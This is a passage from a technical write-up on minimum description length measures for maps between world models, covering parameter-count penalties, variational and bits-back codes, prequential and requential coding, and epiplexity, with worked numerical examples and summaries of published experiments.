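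A two-part code can't use a fixed tolerance like this, because the added loss counts toward its total length. Suppose the sender's activations are uncorrelated with variance 1, the affine map's errors have variance 0.1, and its weights lie between −0.15 and 0.15. Using 4 bits per weight shortens the map term by about 0.64 megabits relative to the standard code length, but the rounding adds about 3.3 megabits to the data term. The grid that minimizes the total length here has about 87 levels, or 6.4 bits per weight.

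A rank penalty grows with the number of directions that the map passes on. Going from rank 8 to rank 9 adds 751 degrees of freedom, or 6.2 kilobits, and an affine map of rank 111 takes about as many bits as an orthogonal map. A sparsity penalty grows with the number of non-zero entries, but the message also has to give their positions. If 90% of the matrix is zero, the remaining values take 122 kilobits, their positions 69 and the offset 3, so a penalty that only counts non-zero entries leaves out more than a third of the message length.

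### Where counting misleads

Two families can have the same number of parameters and very different complexity. Grünwald's example is Fechner's and Stevens's laws, which relate the strength of a stimulus to how strong it feels, Fechner's with a logarithm and Stevens's with a power. Both have two parameters, but Stevens's law can produce more distinguishable patterns and so fits noise better. The same problem arises with maps between models. If a map multiplies each of the 384 activations by its own factor, widening the allowed range of the factors from between 0.9 and 1.1 to between −10 and 10 adds log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits per factor at the same precision. The parameter count stays the same, but the map takes about 2,550 more bits to describe, nearly as many as a permutation takes.

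Counting also charges for directions in which the sender's activations never vary. Dwivedi, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models*, derived a price for linear maps that depends on the data. For one output coordinate, leaving aside the bits for the code's own settings, it is

½ Σ log₂(1 + ρᵢwᵢ²/σ²) bits.

The sum runs over the principal directions of the input. Here ρᵢ is the total squared input along direction i, wᵢ is the true map's weight on that direction, and σ² is the noise variance. If the input varies along direction i, ρᵢ grows with n and the direction's term approaches ½ log₂ n plus a constant. The term is zero if the input never varies along that direction, because ρᵢ is then zero.

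Counting only the parameters that affect the data can change which family has the shorter description. If the 384 activations vary in only 100 directions, 38,784 of the affine map's parameters affect the data, compared with 33,350 of the orthogonal map's. The difference in description length is then 45 kilobits instead of 617. The unused directions add nothing to the description length, but they can still cause errors because the agent may later reach states that vary in them.

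Some changes to a map's weights leave its function unchanged. Software usually stores a rank-8 matrix as the product of two thin matrices with 6,144 entries in total. That is 64 more than the rank-8 matrix's degrees of freedom, because inserting an invertible 8×8 matrix and its inverse between the factors doesn't change the product. Bansal and colleagues put a normalisation step after their 1×1 convolution, so multiplying all of a channel's weights by ten has practically no effect on the output. But it changes any description length based on the size of the weights or on rounding them to a fixed grid.

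The data term depends on the variance that the code for errors assumes. Suppose the orthogonal map leaves a mean squared error of 0.11 per activation and the affine map leaves 0.10. If the code assumes a variance of 0.1, the affine map saves 28 bits per observation, more than the 6.2 bits its extra parameters require. If the code assumes a variance of 1, the affine map saves only 2.8 bits, and the orthogonal map gives the shorter total description. Measuring activations in different units without adjusting the variance has the same effect. Fitting the variance to each map's errors removes this dependence, and the affine map then saves 26 bits per observation in any units.

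World models also produce sequences in which neighbouring frames are nearly alike. If only one frame in ten contains new information, 100,000 frames support no more precision than 10,000 independent ones. Using 10,000 as the sample size reduces the standard code length only from 8.3 to 6.6 bits per parameter, but a data term that codes each frame separately still counts each error about ten times, so the total favours wide families too strongly.

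Finally, counting parameters overstates the description length of a map that happens to have a short definition. Rissanen proved in 1984 that, special cases aside, no code can on average avoid an overhead of about (k/2) log n bits, a result that *A Probabilistic Approach to Lexical Semantic Knowledge Acquisition and Structural Disambiguation* sets out. But the right map may be a special case. Reversing the order of the units takes 2,750 bits to encode as a permutation, although a few words describe it. The discrete cosine transform, a standard tool in image compression, is an orthogonal map with a one-line formula, yet its parameter count gives it a length of 611 kilobits, nearly all of them unnecessary. A rank penalty need not help, because some matrices are highly structured and still have high rank. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* describes transformer weights of this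 kind, which rank factorisation cannot easily compress.

### L1 and L2 penalties as codes

An L1 penalty adds the absolute values of the weights to the training loss, and an L2 penalty adds their squares. Each corresponds to a code based on an assumed distribution of weights. For L2 the distribution is normal, and with standard deviation τ and grid spacing Δ, a weight w costs

w²/(2τ² ln 2) + log₂(τ√(2π)/Δ) bits.

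For L1 it is the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. With scale b, the cost is

|w|/(b ln 2) + log₂(2b/Δ) bits.

The penalty is the first term in each formula. The second term is the same for every weight, so it does not affect the training of a single map on a fixed grid. It does affect comparisons between families, because its total grows with the number of weights. In the quantisation example above, with τ = 0.05 and the best grid, the L2 penalty contributes an average of 0.7 bits per weight and the second term contributes 5.2.

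The strength of the penalty also matters, because code lengths must satisfy Kraft's inequality, which limits how many messages can have short codewords. If the strength is chosen by trial and error, the total may not be in bits. Barron (2014), in *Information Theoretic validity of Penalized Likelihood*, calls a penalty "codelength valid" if the penalised loss satisfies the inequality, and reports that the L1 penalty in linear regression qualifies. *Minimum Description Length Principle in Supervised Learning with Application to Lasso* (2016) proves this for a weighted version when the coefficients satisfy certain conditions.

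Experiments with small networks suggest that L1 and L2 penalties are poor substitutes for a code length. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) compares them with the full description length on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Minimising the full description length gave a network with 1 unit and 7 connections that reached the best possible loss on new strings. The L1 network had 6 units and 23 connections, and its test loss was more than twice as high. The L2 network had 6 units and 33 connections, and its test loss was infinite because it gave zero probability to something that occurred.

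Gradient descent can't easily minimise a true code length because the loss surface becomes highly irregular, as *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) explains. A designer can instead train maps with an L1 or L2 penalty and choose the one with the shortest code, but the best map may not be among them. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started training from networks that already solved their tasks perfectly, and found that both penalties pushed the networks away from those solutions.

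## Variational code lengths

A parameter count assigns the same number of bits to every weight, although the data may determine one weight to three decimal places and another not at all. A *variational code*, which Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp proposed for neural networks in 1993, sends each weight only as precisely as needed. It describes a map by a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set of values, and training adjusts that distribution to minimize the total description length.

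### The code length and the price of one weight

Before seeing the data, the designer chooses a prior distribution α over the weights. Training then produces a second distribution β, the *variational posterior*, which usually gives each weight a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation. The code length is

L(β) = KL(β ‖ α) + E_β[−log₂ p(y | x, w)],

where w stands for the weights, x for the inputs and y for the data to be explained. For a bridge, x is the new model's states and y the old model's. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from α to β serves as the map term. The data term is an average over weights drawn from β.

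For a weight with prior mean 0, prior standard deviation τ, posterior mean μ and posterior standard deviation s, the divergence is

log₂(τ/s) + (s² + μ² − τ²)/(2τ² ln 2) bits.

With τ = 1, μ = 0.5 and s = 0.1, this is 3.32 − 0.53 = 2.79 bits. A weight whose posterior equals its prior adds no bits, which is correct for a weight that has no effect on the data, such as one that multiplies an activation that is always zero.

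If each of the 147,840 parameters of the affine map between 384-dimensional states took 2.79 bits, the map term would be 412 kilobits, a third of the 1.23 megabits from the standard count. This shorter map term is useful only if the map still works when noise with standard deviation 0.1 is added to every weight. In the earlier quantisation example (100,000 pairs, error variance 0.1), this noise would add a variance of 3.84 to each output and lengthen the data term by about 100 megabits. The best s for that example is 0.001, the standard error of each weight. With a prior that matches the typical size of the weights (τ = 0.05), each weight then takes 5.6 bits and the whole map takes 834 kilobits.

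Rounding the same weights to the best grid would add only a quarter of a bit per weight to the total description, or 38 kilobits in all. The main benefit of the variational code is that training finds a suitable precision for each weight, even in nonlinear maps whose standard errors have no simple formula.

### The bits-back argument

Encoding a map drawn from β with the prior α takes more than KL(β ‖ α) bits, but the difference can be recovered with the *bits-back* argument. In this argument, Alice has the inputs and outputs, and Bob has only the inputs.

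1. Alice and Bob agree on the map's architecture, the prior and a deterministic training procedure.
2. Alice trains on the data and obtains β.
3. Alice takes some other message that she needs to send anyway, compressed so that its bits look random, and uses those bits to choose weights w from β. This uses up −log₂ β(w) bits of the other message.
4. She sends w, encoded with the prior, in −log₂ α(w) bits.
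5. She sends y, encoded with the help of w, in −log₂ p(y | x, w) bits.
6. Bob decodes w and then y. He now has all the data, so he repeats the training and obtains β too.
7. Bob works out which bits would have led Alice to choose w, and so recovers that part of the other message.

The net code length is the number of bits sent in steps 4 and 5 minus the number recovered in step 7. Its average over β is L(β). Alice has to round the weights to some fine grid, but a finer grid adds equally to the bits sent and the bits recovered, so it doesn't change the net length. *Practical Lossless Compression with Latent Variables using Bits Back Coding* (2019) describes the same procedure for hidden variables in a data compressor. The sender chooses a value by decoding the extra bits, and the receiver recovers those bits by encoding the value again.

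Step 6 works only because Bob receives the data, so it can't be used to send a bridge alone. *Soft Weight-Sharing for Neural Network Compression* (2017) also describes bits-back coding as often impractical in real-world settings. In *Minimal Random Code Learning*, Havasi, Peharz and Hernández-Lobato (2018) showed how to send the weights without the data. Alice and Bob share a random number generator and use it to draw the same list of about 2^KL weight sets from the prior. Alice picks one with probability proportional to β(w)/α(w) and sends its position in the list, which takes about KL(β ‖ α) bits. The list for a whole network would be impossibly long, so Havasi and colleagues divide the weights into blocks of at most about 20 bits and adjust the remaining weights after fixing each block. They reduced LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, from 1,720 kilobytes to 1.52, while its test error rose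 from 0.7% to 0.96%.

A bridge needs this extra step because the agent computes U(φ(x)) with a single map, while β describes a distribution over maps. With a pseudorandom generator, the generator's code, its seed and the list positions form a program that outputs one set of weights. The length of that program is an upper bound on the complexity of the map with those weights.

### Where the slack comes from

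The variational code approximates the Bayesian code, which averages the data's probability over all weights allowed by the prior:

L_Bayes = −log₂ ∫ p(y | x, w) α(w) dw.

By Bayes' rule, the exact posterior over the weights is p(y | x, w) α(w) divided by that integral. Substituting this into the formula for L(β) gives

L(β) = L_Bayes + KL(β ‖ exact posterior).

A divergence is never negative, so the variational code is never shorter than the Bayesian one. They are equal only if β is the exact posterior. The Bayesian code can also be inefficient if the prior is poor, so the variational code can be too long because of the prior, because β differs from the posterior, or both.

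A prior that is too wide wastes bits on values that no weight takes. If typical weights are 0.05, each weight takes 3.6 more bits with τ = 1 than with τ = 0.05, which adds about 530 kilobits for the affine map. A prior that is too narrow is much worse: τ = 0.005 adds 68 bits per weight. The obvious remedy is to fit τ to the trained weights, since sending one number per layer takes very few bits.

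Fitting a separate τ to every weight gives a code length that is too short. *Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression* (Tran, Duong and colleagues, 2025) treats the prior scales as extra parameters, one per weight, and optimises them together with β. In the single-weight example above, this would lower the code length from 2.79 to 2.35 bits. But Bob also needs to know τ, and the paper's formula does not include the bits for sending it.

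The usual choice of β, a diagonal Gaussian, adds further slack because it treats the weights as independent, although the data often determine a combination of weights much better than each one separately. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, a weight change on one can largely offset a change on the other. For a linear map, ignoring this dependence loses 1.2 bits per pair of weights, rising to 2.8 bits at a correlation of 0.99.

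The loss can be large for a bridge. Suppose the sender's 384 activations vary equally in only 100 directions, which do not line up with individual units. For each output coordinate, the data determine 100 combinations of weights and leave 284 free. Every weight contributes to the determined combinations, so a diagonal β has to give all 384 weights a small variance. With the prior, error variance and sample size used above, the part of the affine map's code length that depends on the weights' precision is 832 kilobits with a diagonal β, compared with 254 for the Bayesian code.

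The 578 kilobits of slack are avoidable for this map. Bob has the inputs, so he can compute their principal directions himself, and Alice can describe the weights along those directions. The exact posterior is then diagonal, and the slack disappears. For an affine map with direct matching and a known error variance, L_Bayes has a formula, so no variational approximation is necessary. The approximation is needed for nonlinear bridges and for label targets, where generally no rotation makes the weights independent.

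### Blier and Ollivier's comparison

In 2018, Blier and Ollivier tested the variational code on whole image classifiers. They calculated how many bits are needed to send the labels of 60,000 MNIST digits, or of 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, to a receiver who already has the images. They compared the variational code with others, including the prequential code, which sends the labels in order and encodes each batch with a network trained on the earlier batches.

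| Code | MNIST, kilobits | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10, kilobits | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (no model) | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Pruned and quantised network | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Weights confined to a random subspace | over 9.28 | 90% | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
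| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |
| Prequential, switching between models | 4.05 | 99.5% | 34.6 | 93.3% |

The figures marked "over" are lower bounds because they count the weights but not the data term. The paper reports the variational results inconsistently. Its text and an appendix give 24.1 kilobits and 95.5% accuracy for MNIST, and 61.6% accuracy for CIFAR-10. With either set of figures, the prequential code is five to six times shorter than the variational code on MNIST and about half as long on CIFAR-10.

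The variational code did pass one basic test. Ordinary training lets a network memorise random labels, but when Blier and Ollivier trained variationally on MNIST with random labels, the code length settled at that of the uniform code and the weights held no information. With the real labels, the total code length was well below that of the uniform code, and about half of it described the weights.

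Blier and Ollivier (2018) could not explain why the variational code was so much longer than the prequential one, even though training minimises the variational code length directly. They suggested that the optimiser might not have reached the best β, that a diagonal Gaussian might approximate the exact posterior poorly, or that the Bayesian code itself might be longer than the prequential one. They doubted that the prior was the cause, because priors with different variances gave similar results. The comparison also uses the best network for each code instead of the same network for both. On CIFAR-10, the best prequential result came from a 13-layer convolutional network trained with altered copies of the images. These copies add knowledge about which changes preserve a label, and the variational networks were trained without them.

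Havasi and colleagues compressed LeNet-5 to 1.52 kilobytes, or about 12 kilobits, which suggests a better variational code for MNIST was possible. If the network makes errors on the training images at the same rate as on the test images, listing and correcting those errors takes another 6.5 kilobits. The total of about 19 kilobits is less than 22.2 kilobits, but still more than four times the prequential figure.

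The variational code also favoured smaller networks than cross-validation would have selected, and these were less accurate. Slack is a likely reason. A large network has many weights that can offset one another, and a diagonal β has to pay for each as if it mattered on its own. The noise in the weights also passes through every layer, which lengthens the data term. (Part of the accuracy gap on MNIST has a simpler cause: Blier and Ollivier tested a random draw from β instead of the mean weights, which usually do better.)

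The same bias towards small maps can affect the choice of a bridge. With direct matching, the effect may be modest, because the 578 kilobits of slack calculated above come to 0.015 bits for each of the 38.4 million activations, which a map can offset by reducing its typical error by a further 1%. With labels as the target, a map can save at most 3.3 bits per input, so slack of that size would decide the outcome. If the wider map has more slack and still gets the shorter variational code, its Bayesian code is shorter too, but if the narrower map gets the shorter variational code, that may only reflect the difference in slack.

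### Results for small maps

Stitching layers are much smaller than whole classifiers, and the variational code has done better on maps of that size. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, applied it to *probes*, small networks trained to predict a property from another network's frozen activations. They trained a probe with two hidden layers to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. In a control task, they gave each distinct word one random tag, which the probe could only memorise. For β, they used a prior from *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning* (2017) that encourages training to remove whole units.

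| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control | Variational kilobits, real / control | Prequential kilobits, real / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| First contextual layer | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| Second contextual layer | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At the embedding layer, the probe predicts the random tags more accurately than the real ones, but it needs a much longer description to do so. Code length ranked the two tasks correctly at all ten probe sizes, while accuracy ranked them wrongly at eight. For the first contextual layer, training cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones. The variational code was also slightly shorter than the prequential one throughout, the opposite of Blier and Ollivier's result. Voita and Titov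 speculate that the earlier result was due to the particular variational method used.

They conclude that the two codes agree, but the codes disagree in some of their other results. On seven more language tasks, they compared layers of the trained ELMo with layers of a version with random weights above the embeddings. For recognising named entities and classifying relations, the variational code was shorter on the first contextual layer than on the second, while the prequential code was shorter on the second. For deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code needed 56.8 kilobits on the trained second layer and 54.3 on the random one, while the prequential code needed 55 and 65. Choosing by the variational code on that task would have favoured the random network. The differences between the variational totals are small, so a variational ranking of two bridges deserves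 little trust when their totals are within about 10% of each other.

Tran and colleagues tested the code on choices with known answers. Given paired measurements of two quantities, they fitted one network to predict Y from X and another to predict X from Y, and took the direction with the shorter total code length as the causal one. This gave the right direction for every pair in five of their simpler synthetic benchmarks, and the highest accuracy of the methods compared on a collection of real pairs. Each network had one input and one hidden layer, a far easier case than a bridge with 384 inputs. They also needed a code for the assumed cause. They used a standard normal distribution, which they warn favours causes that are close to normal.

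### Codes with good minima that training does not reach

A normal prior has a further drawback, which better training cannot fix: it has no short code for regularities such as weights that take only a few values. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* looks for codes without such blind spots. It calls a family of codes for transformers *asymptotically optimal* if, for every data set, the shortest code length under limits R on time and memory is at most

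min over f of [K_R(f) − log₂ p(Y | X; f)] + a constant.

Here K_R(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f within those limits, and the constant does not depend on the data. As the limits grow, the bound falls towards the ideal two-part code.

The existence proof for such codes compiles programs into transformer weights. Extra tokens at the start of the input hold the program, and the remaining weights form an interpreter that runs it. The prior gives probability 2^(−|z|) to the weights that hold a program of |z| bits, so encoding those weights takes |z| bits. The constant covers fixed overhead such as the choice of interpreter, and it could change which of two bridges has the shorter total if they differ by only a few hundred bits.

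This construction is of little use for training, so the paper also gives a variational version that gradient descent can optimize. Each group of weights shares a prior, which is a mixture of normal distributions. Training adjusts the mixture's centres and widths, and the bits needed to describe them count toward the total code length. A mixture can encode some weights in fewer bits than a single normal prior can. Suppose a weight's sign carries one bit of information. Getting the sign right 99.9% of the time takes at least 1.7 bits with a single normal prior, but only 1 bit with a mixture that has narrow peaks at −1 and 1, and the sign is then almost never wrong.

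For bridges, such a prior captures much of what a parameter count misses. When the weights take only a few distinct values, the code length per weight is the entropy of the value frequencies. A 384×384 permutation matrix has 384 ones among 147,456 entries, so its weights would take about 3,850 bits, plus a small amount for the prior. This is not far above the 2,750 bits of a code designed for permutations, and it does not require guessing the family in advance. However, reversing the order of the units takes as many bits as any other permutation, because the mixture depends only on how often values occur, not on where they are.

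The experiments tested whether training finds these short codes. The task was *parity*, deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The training set had 100,000 strings of up to 20 digits, and the test strings had 21 to 40 digits.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Map term, bits | Data term, bits | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | data term only | not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
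| Random | variational | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | variational | 870 | 0 | 100% |

The hand-set solution has a variational code length over 3,000 times shorter than the solution found by training from random weights, and it works on longer strings. The trained solution's code is also far longer than the 100,000 bits needed to send the 100,000 yes-or-no labels directly, without a model. The optimiser could have reached that figure by leaving every weight at its prior.

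A test on a much smaller network suggested a cause. The network had 4 inputs, 16 hidden units and 4 outputs, and only had to copy its input. The best training run from random weights reached 337 bits, compared with 99 for a solution set by hand. In the trained networks, the mixture prior had collapsed into a single broad peak, which no longer allowed short codes.

An affine bridge with a normal prior and direct matching avoids this problem because its best β has a formula. With a nonlinear bridge and a mixture prior, β must be found by training, so a long code may reflect the training run more than the map. However, L(β) is a valid code length for any β, including one not found by training. A designer can therefore start from a least-squares fit, a permutation or a map written by hand, put a narrow β around it, and keep the shortest total. In the parity experiment, only a start of this kind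 showed that a short solution existed.

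## Prequential and requential code lengths

Unlike a variational code, a *prequential code* never describes the weights at all. Alice sends the data in order, and Bob learns the map from the data he has already received. (The name, from Philip Dawid's work in 1984, combines "predictive" and "sequential".)

### Sending the pairs in blocks

For a bridge, Bob already has both world models and the new model's states x, and Alice has to send him the old model's states y.

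1. Alice and Bob agree on the bridge's architecture, its initial weights, the training procedure with its random seed, the order of the pairs and the block sizes.
2. Alice sends the old states in the first block without using a bridge.
3. Both of them train the bridge on all the pairs sent so far. Because they follow the same procedure, they get identical weights.
4. Alice encodes the next block with this bridge, using −log₂ p(y | x) bits for each old state.
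5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until Bob has all the old states, then train once more to get the final bridge.

The prequential code length is the number of bits sent in steps 2 and 4. Apart from the bits for the first block, it is the sum of the bridge's losses on pairs it had not yet been trained on.

Suppose the old model has ten states and Alice sends four blocks of 1,000 pairs.

| Block | Pairs used for training | Bits per pair | Bits |
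|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.32 | 3,320 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1.2 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 0.6 | 600 |
| 4 | 3,000 | 0.5 | 500 |

The total is 5,620 bits, compared with about 13,300 for sending every old state without a bridge. If the final bridge needs 0.4 bits per pair, Bob would have needed only 1,600 bits with that bridge from the start. The other 4,020 bits are the usual estimate of the map term. The first block contributes 2,920 of them, and the later blocks contribute 800, 200 and 100.

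A designer who only wants to compare total description lengths can skip this last step, because adding the 1,600 bits back gives 5,620 again. The split matters when the designer wants to know the map term itself or predict the total for a different number of pairs.

### Fast learning gives a short code

This calculation does not use the number of parameters. A bridge with a million weights and the same losses would also have an estimated map term of 4,020 bits, while the standard parameter count would give it about 6 megabits.

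Parameters can still matter indirectly, by slowing down learning. In direct matching with an affine map between 384-dimensional states, a least-squares fit to i pairs with k parameters per output needs about k/(2i ln 2) more bits for each activation than the best map does. From the 10,000th pair to the 100,000th, the extra bits total about 250 kilobits over 384 outputs with 385 parameters each. The standard count rises by the same amount over that range, so the prequential code saves nothing here. But if the sender's activations vary in only 100 directions and training starts from zero weights, gradient descent never changes the weights in the unused directions. The total is then about 64 kilobits, without any adjustment by the designer.

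The code length also depends on choices that have little to do with the final map:

- **Initial weights.** If the agreed starting point is already the right map, the estimated map term is close to zero. This is legitimate only if Alice and Bob could have agreed on it before seeing the pairs. Otherwise the message has to include the starting weights.
- **Optimiser.** Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a high learning rate may reach a lower final loss but predict worse early on, which lengthens the code.
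- **Order.** For randomly shuffled data, the order adds noise but doesn't change the average code length. The frames of a world model come in sequence, though, and if the first blocks cover only one room, the losses rise again when the agent enters the next one.
- **Block sizes.** Suppose that a bridge trained on the first 100 pairs already needs only 2 bits per pair. Splitting the first block into 100 and 900 pairs then shortens its code from 3,320 bits to 2,132. The final bridge is the same, but its estimated map term falls from 4,020 bits to 2,832.

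Bridges should therefore be compared using the same order and the same blocks. Even then, wide families are at a disadvantage in the early blocks, where they have too few pairs to fit. Blier and Ollivier shortened their codes by switching between models as the data grew.

### From a network's states to human labels

Nobody seems to have tested prequential codes on bridges between world models. The closest work is by Voita and Titov, who used probes to map a language model's activations to human-assigned labels for words and phrases. The code for real part-of-speech tags was much shorter than the code for random ones, even at the layer where the probe predicted the random tags more accurately.

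Their training set for that task has about 950,000 words and 45 tags. The first block is 0.1% of the data, and each later block roughly doubles the amount sent. Sending the first block without a model takes about 5.2 kilobits, or 5% of the total for the best layer, so the choice of first block matters much less than in the example above. The difference between the two tasks comes from their learning curves, since a few examples are enough to learn most of the real tagging rule, while random tags have to be learned word by word.

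Code length was also more stable than accuracy. With one random seed, ELMo's first contextual layer had an accuracy of 97.48% and the second 97.31%. With another seed, the accuracies were 97.38% and 97.48%, which reversed the ranking. The layers' code lengths were well separated and in the same order for all five seeds.

The figures below compare the first contextual layer of the trained ELMo with the same layer of the version with random weights above the word embeddings.

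| Task | Accuracy, trained / random | Prequential kilobits, trained / random | Kilobits from word embeddings alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8% / 95.7% | 192 / 294 | 462 |
| Type of phrase | 86.4% / 77.6% | 570 / 1,081 | 1,149 |
| Named entities | 95.0% / 93.5% | 27 / 35 | 40 |
| Semantic roles | 91.9% / 84.4% | 212 / 365 | 381 |
| Coreference | 92.9% / 90.7% | 51 / 65 | 60 |

For named entities, random weights lower accuracy by only 1.5 points but make the code 30% longer. For coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing), the random layer gives a longer code than the embeddings alone, although its accuracy is slightly higher (90.7% against 89.9%).

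These results show that the code can distinguish real structure from no structure. Choosing a bridge is harder, because the candidates may all capture real structure and there is no random task to check their ranking against. The labels are also much simpler than the states of a second network.

### Epiplexity: a two-part code with a time limit

The split between map term and data term needs a definition that the estimates can aim at. Finzi and colleagues provide one that takes computing time into account. Given a time limit T, they consider every program P that can both draw samples and compute probabilities within that limit, and choose the one that minimises

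|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and X is the data. The length of the chosen program is the *epiplexity* of X, and the second term is its *time-bounded entropy*. Uniformly random strings have very low epiplexity, because a very short program describes their distribution, and very high entropy.

The conditional form minimises |P| + E[−log₂ P(Y | X)], where the program receives X as input and predicts only Y. Another version gives the program a fixed string, such as a trained model. Combining the two yields the bridge rule with a time limit, where X is the new states, Y is the old states, and the fixed string contains both world models. Epiplexity is then |P|, the length of the map that gives the shortest total description among maps that run fast enough.

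One of the paper's experiments shows how much the time limit matters. A simple rule updates a row of 64 cells, each 0 or 1, and a transformer is given the initial row and has to predict the row after 48 updates. For every rule, "apply the rule 48 times" is an exact description of the map. Under rule 15 the transformer learned quickly, and the measured epiplexity was low. Under rule 30 it learned almost nothing, so nearly all the bits were in the data term. Under rule 54 it learned slowly and steadily, and the epiplexity was high.

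In another test with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared this direct prediction with a network that writes out the intermediate rows. With little computation, direct prediction gave the shorter total. Above a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step network suddenly did better, and both the total and the epiplexity dropped. A map can therefore become much shorter when the designer allows more computation, even for the same data.

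To estimate epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues train networks of many sizes and keep the one with the shortest total description length for each computing budget. They give two ways to measure the network's own description length.

### Why the area under the loss curve is not a bound

The simpler measurement is the one used in the worked example. If P_i is the model before step i, Z_i the data sent at that step and P_M the final model, the estimate is

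Σ [log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) − log₂ 1/P_M(Z_i)].

On a plot of loss against data, this is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss.

The argument for the estimate starts from a theorem called symmetry of information. Up to small terms, the complexity of the final model equals the complexity of the data and model together, minus the complexity of the data given the model. The estimate replaces the last two complexities, which are unknown, with code lengths. But each code length is an upper bound on the complexity it replaces, and subtracting one upper bound from another doesn't give a bound in either direction.

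In the four-block example, the codes give upper bounds of about 5,620 bits for the joint complexity and 1,600 bits for the data given the bridge. The difference, 4,020 bits, is an estimate of the bridge's complexity that can be too low or too high. If the true values are 5,000 and 900, the bridge's complexity is 4,100 bits, but if they are 5,000 and 1,500, it is 3,500. The only safe upper bound on the bridge's complexity is 5,620 bits plus the length of the training program, because a program that reproduces both the data and the bridge also reproduces the bridge.

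The argument has a second gap. Symmetry of information doesn't hold under a time limit, so even if a program of the estimated length exists, it may run far too slowly to meet that limit.

Researchers also disagree about which final loss to subtract. Donoway and colleagues subtract the loss on held-out data and call the result *excess description length*. They prove that its average is non-negative if training steps do not, on average, worsen predictions on new data. It should be about zero for random labels, but it can fall below zero if the network memorises them and becomes overconfident, because its loss on new data keeps rising.

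*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* uses the final loss on the training data instead, and proves that the resulting estimate is, on average, at least as large as a description length of the weights. That length comes from a code based on how often the training procedure produces each set of weights when the labels vary. The theorem requires the trained network to fit its labels nearly perfectly, but not to memorise them so completely that the weights reveal the labels. Three of the 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100 underfitted so badly that the estimate was negative. Crude maps between world models also leave large errors, so the theorem may not cover the maps that the rule is most likely to choose when data are scarce.

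Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, this estimate had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test loss. A high correlation is partly to be expected, because the gap is largely built into the estimate. The prequential code adds up losses on data not yet in the training set, and the estimate then subtracts losses on data already in it.

### Requential coding

A prequential code reproduces the exact data, including their unpredictable details. In the four-block example, Bob would keep receiving about 0.4 bits per pair even if the bridge had nothing left to learn. To describe only the bridge, Alice can send any pairs that train Bob's bridge to compute the same map, even if they differ from the original pairs.

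This is the idea behind *requential coding*, which Qiu, Finzi and colleagues developed for generative models of text and images (*Requential Coding*, 2026). A bridge receives the new states as input, so it only has to generate the old states. Alice trains a bridge, the *teacher*, on the real pairs. She and Bob each have a copy of another bridge, the *student*, which the code will describe.

1. For a batch of new states, Alice and Bob use the student and a shared random number generator to produce the same numbered list of candidate batches of old states.
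2. Alice picks a candidate by a rule which ensures that her choices follow the teacher's distribution, and sends its number.
3. Both train the student on that batch.
4. Alice trains the teacher further if she wishes, and they repeat the procedure.

Havasi and colleagues used a similar list to send weights. Here the list contains training data, and the average message length over all steps is at most

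Σ [KL_t + 2 log₂(1 + KL_t) + 5.21] bits,

where KL_t is the divergence of the student's distribution from the teacher's for the batch at step t. When the student already predicts what the teacher predicts, the divergence is zero, however random the data are.

Suppose the student gives ten old states equal probability, while the teacher gives one of them 91% and each of the others 1%. The divergence is 2.6 bits. A single pair would take up to 11.5 bits because of the other two terms. In a batch of 1,000 such pairs, those terms add only 28 bits to the 2,600 bits of divergence. Once the student matches the teacher, each further batch takes about 5 bits. A prequential code would still need 0.72 bits per pair, or 720 bits per batch.

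Alice cannot send a large batch, because she would have to examine roughly 2^2600 candidates. She could split the batch into smaller ones, but the code would be longer. The designer can measure the code length without sending anything, by drawing training data directly from the teacher, training the student on it and adding up the divergences. According to Qiu and colleagues, this takes about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training. Finzi and colleagues found it 2 to 10 times slower than the prequential estimate in practice, mainly because generating long sequences is slow.

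Requential coding avoids both faults of the area estimate. The messages explicitly describe the student, so their length is an upper bound and involves no subtraction. Bob can also decode them in about the time training takes. Adding the student's loss on the real pairs gives a proper two-part code.

If the teacher never changes and already matches the true distribution, the requential length is approximately the area under the loss curve. In the four-block example, that would again be about 4,020 bits. A teacher that stays only slightly ahead of the student gives a shorter code, because the gap between them is small at every step. The area estimate is therefore usually too high, typically by a factor of several in the comparisons by Finzi and colleagues. The two estimates mostly gave the same ranking of similar datasets, but this is not guaranteed.

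Qiu and colleagues compared the codes on transformers with 100 million parameters, trained on 2 billion tokens of text or images. The requential code took less than 4 bits per parameter on all three datasets. The prequential code took more than 32 bits, so it was longer than the uncompressed weights. The requential code was far shorter on random strings, where there is nothing to learn, than on text or images. The prequential code had similar lengths on all of them.

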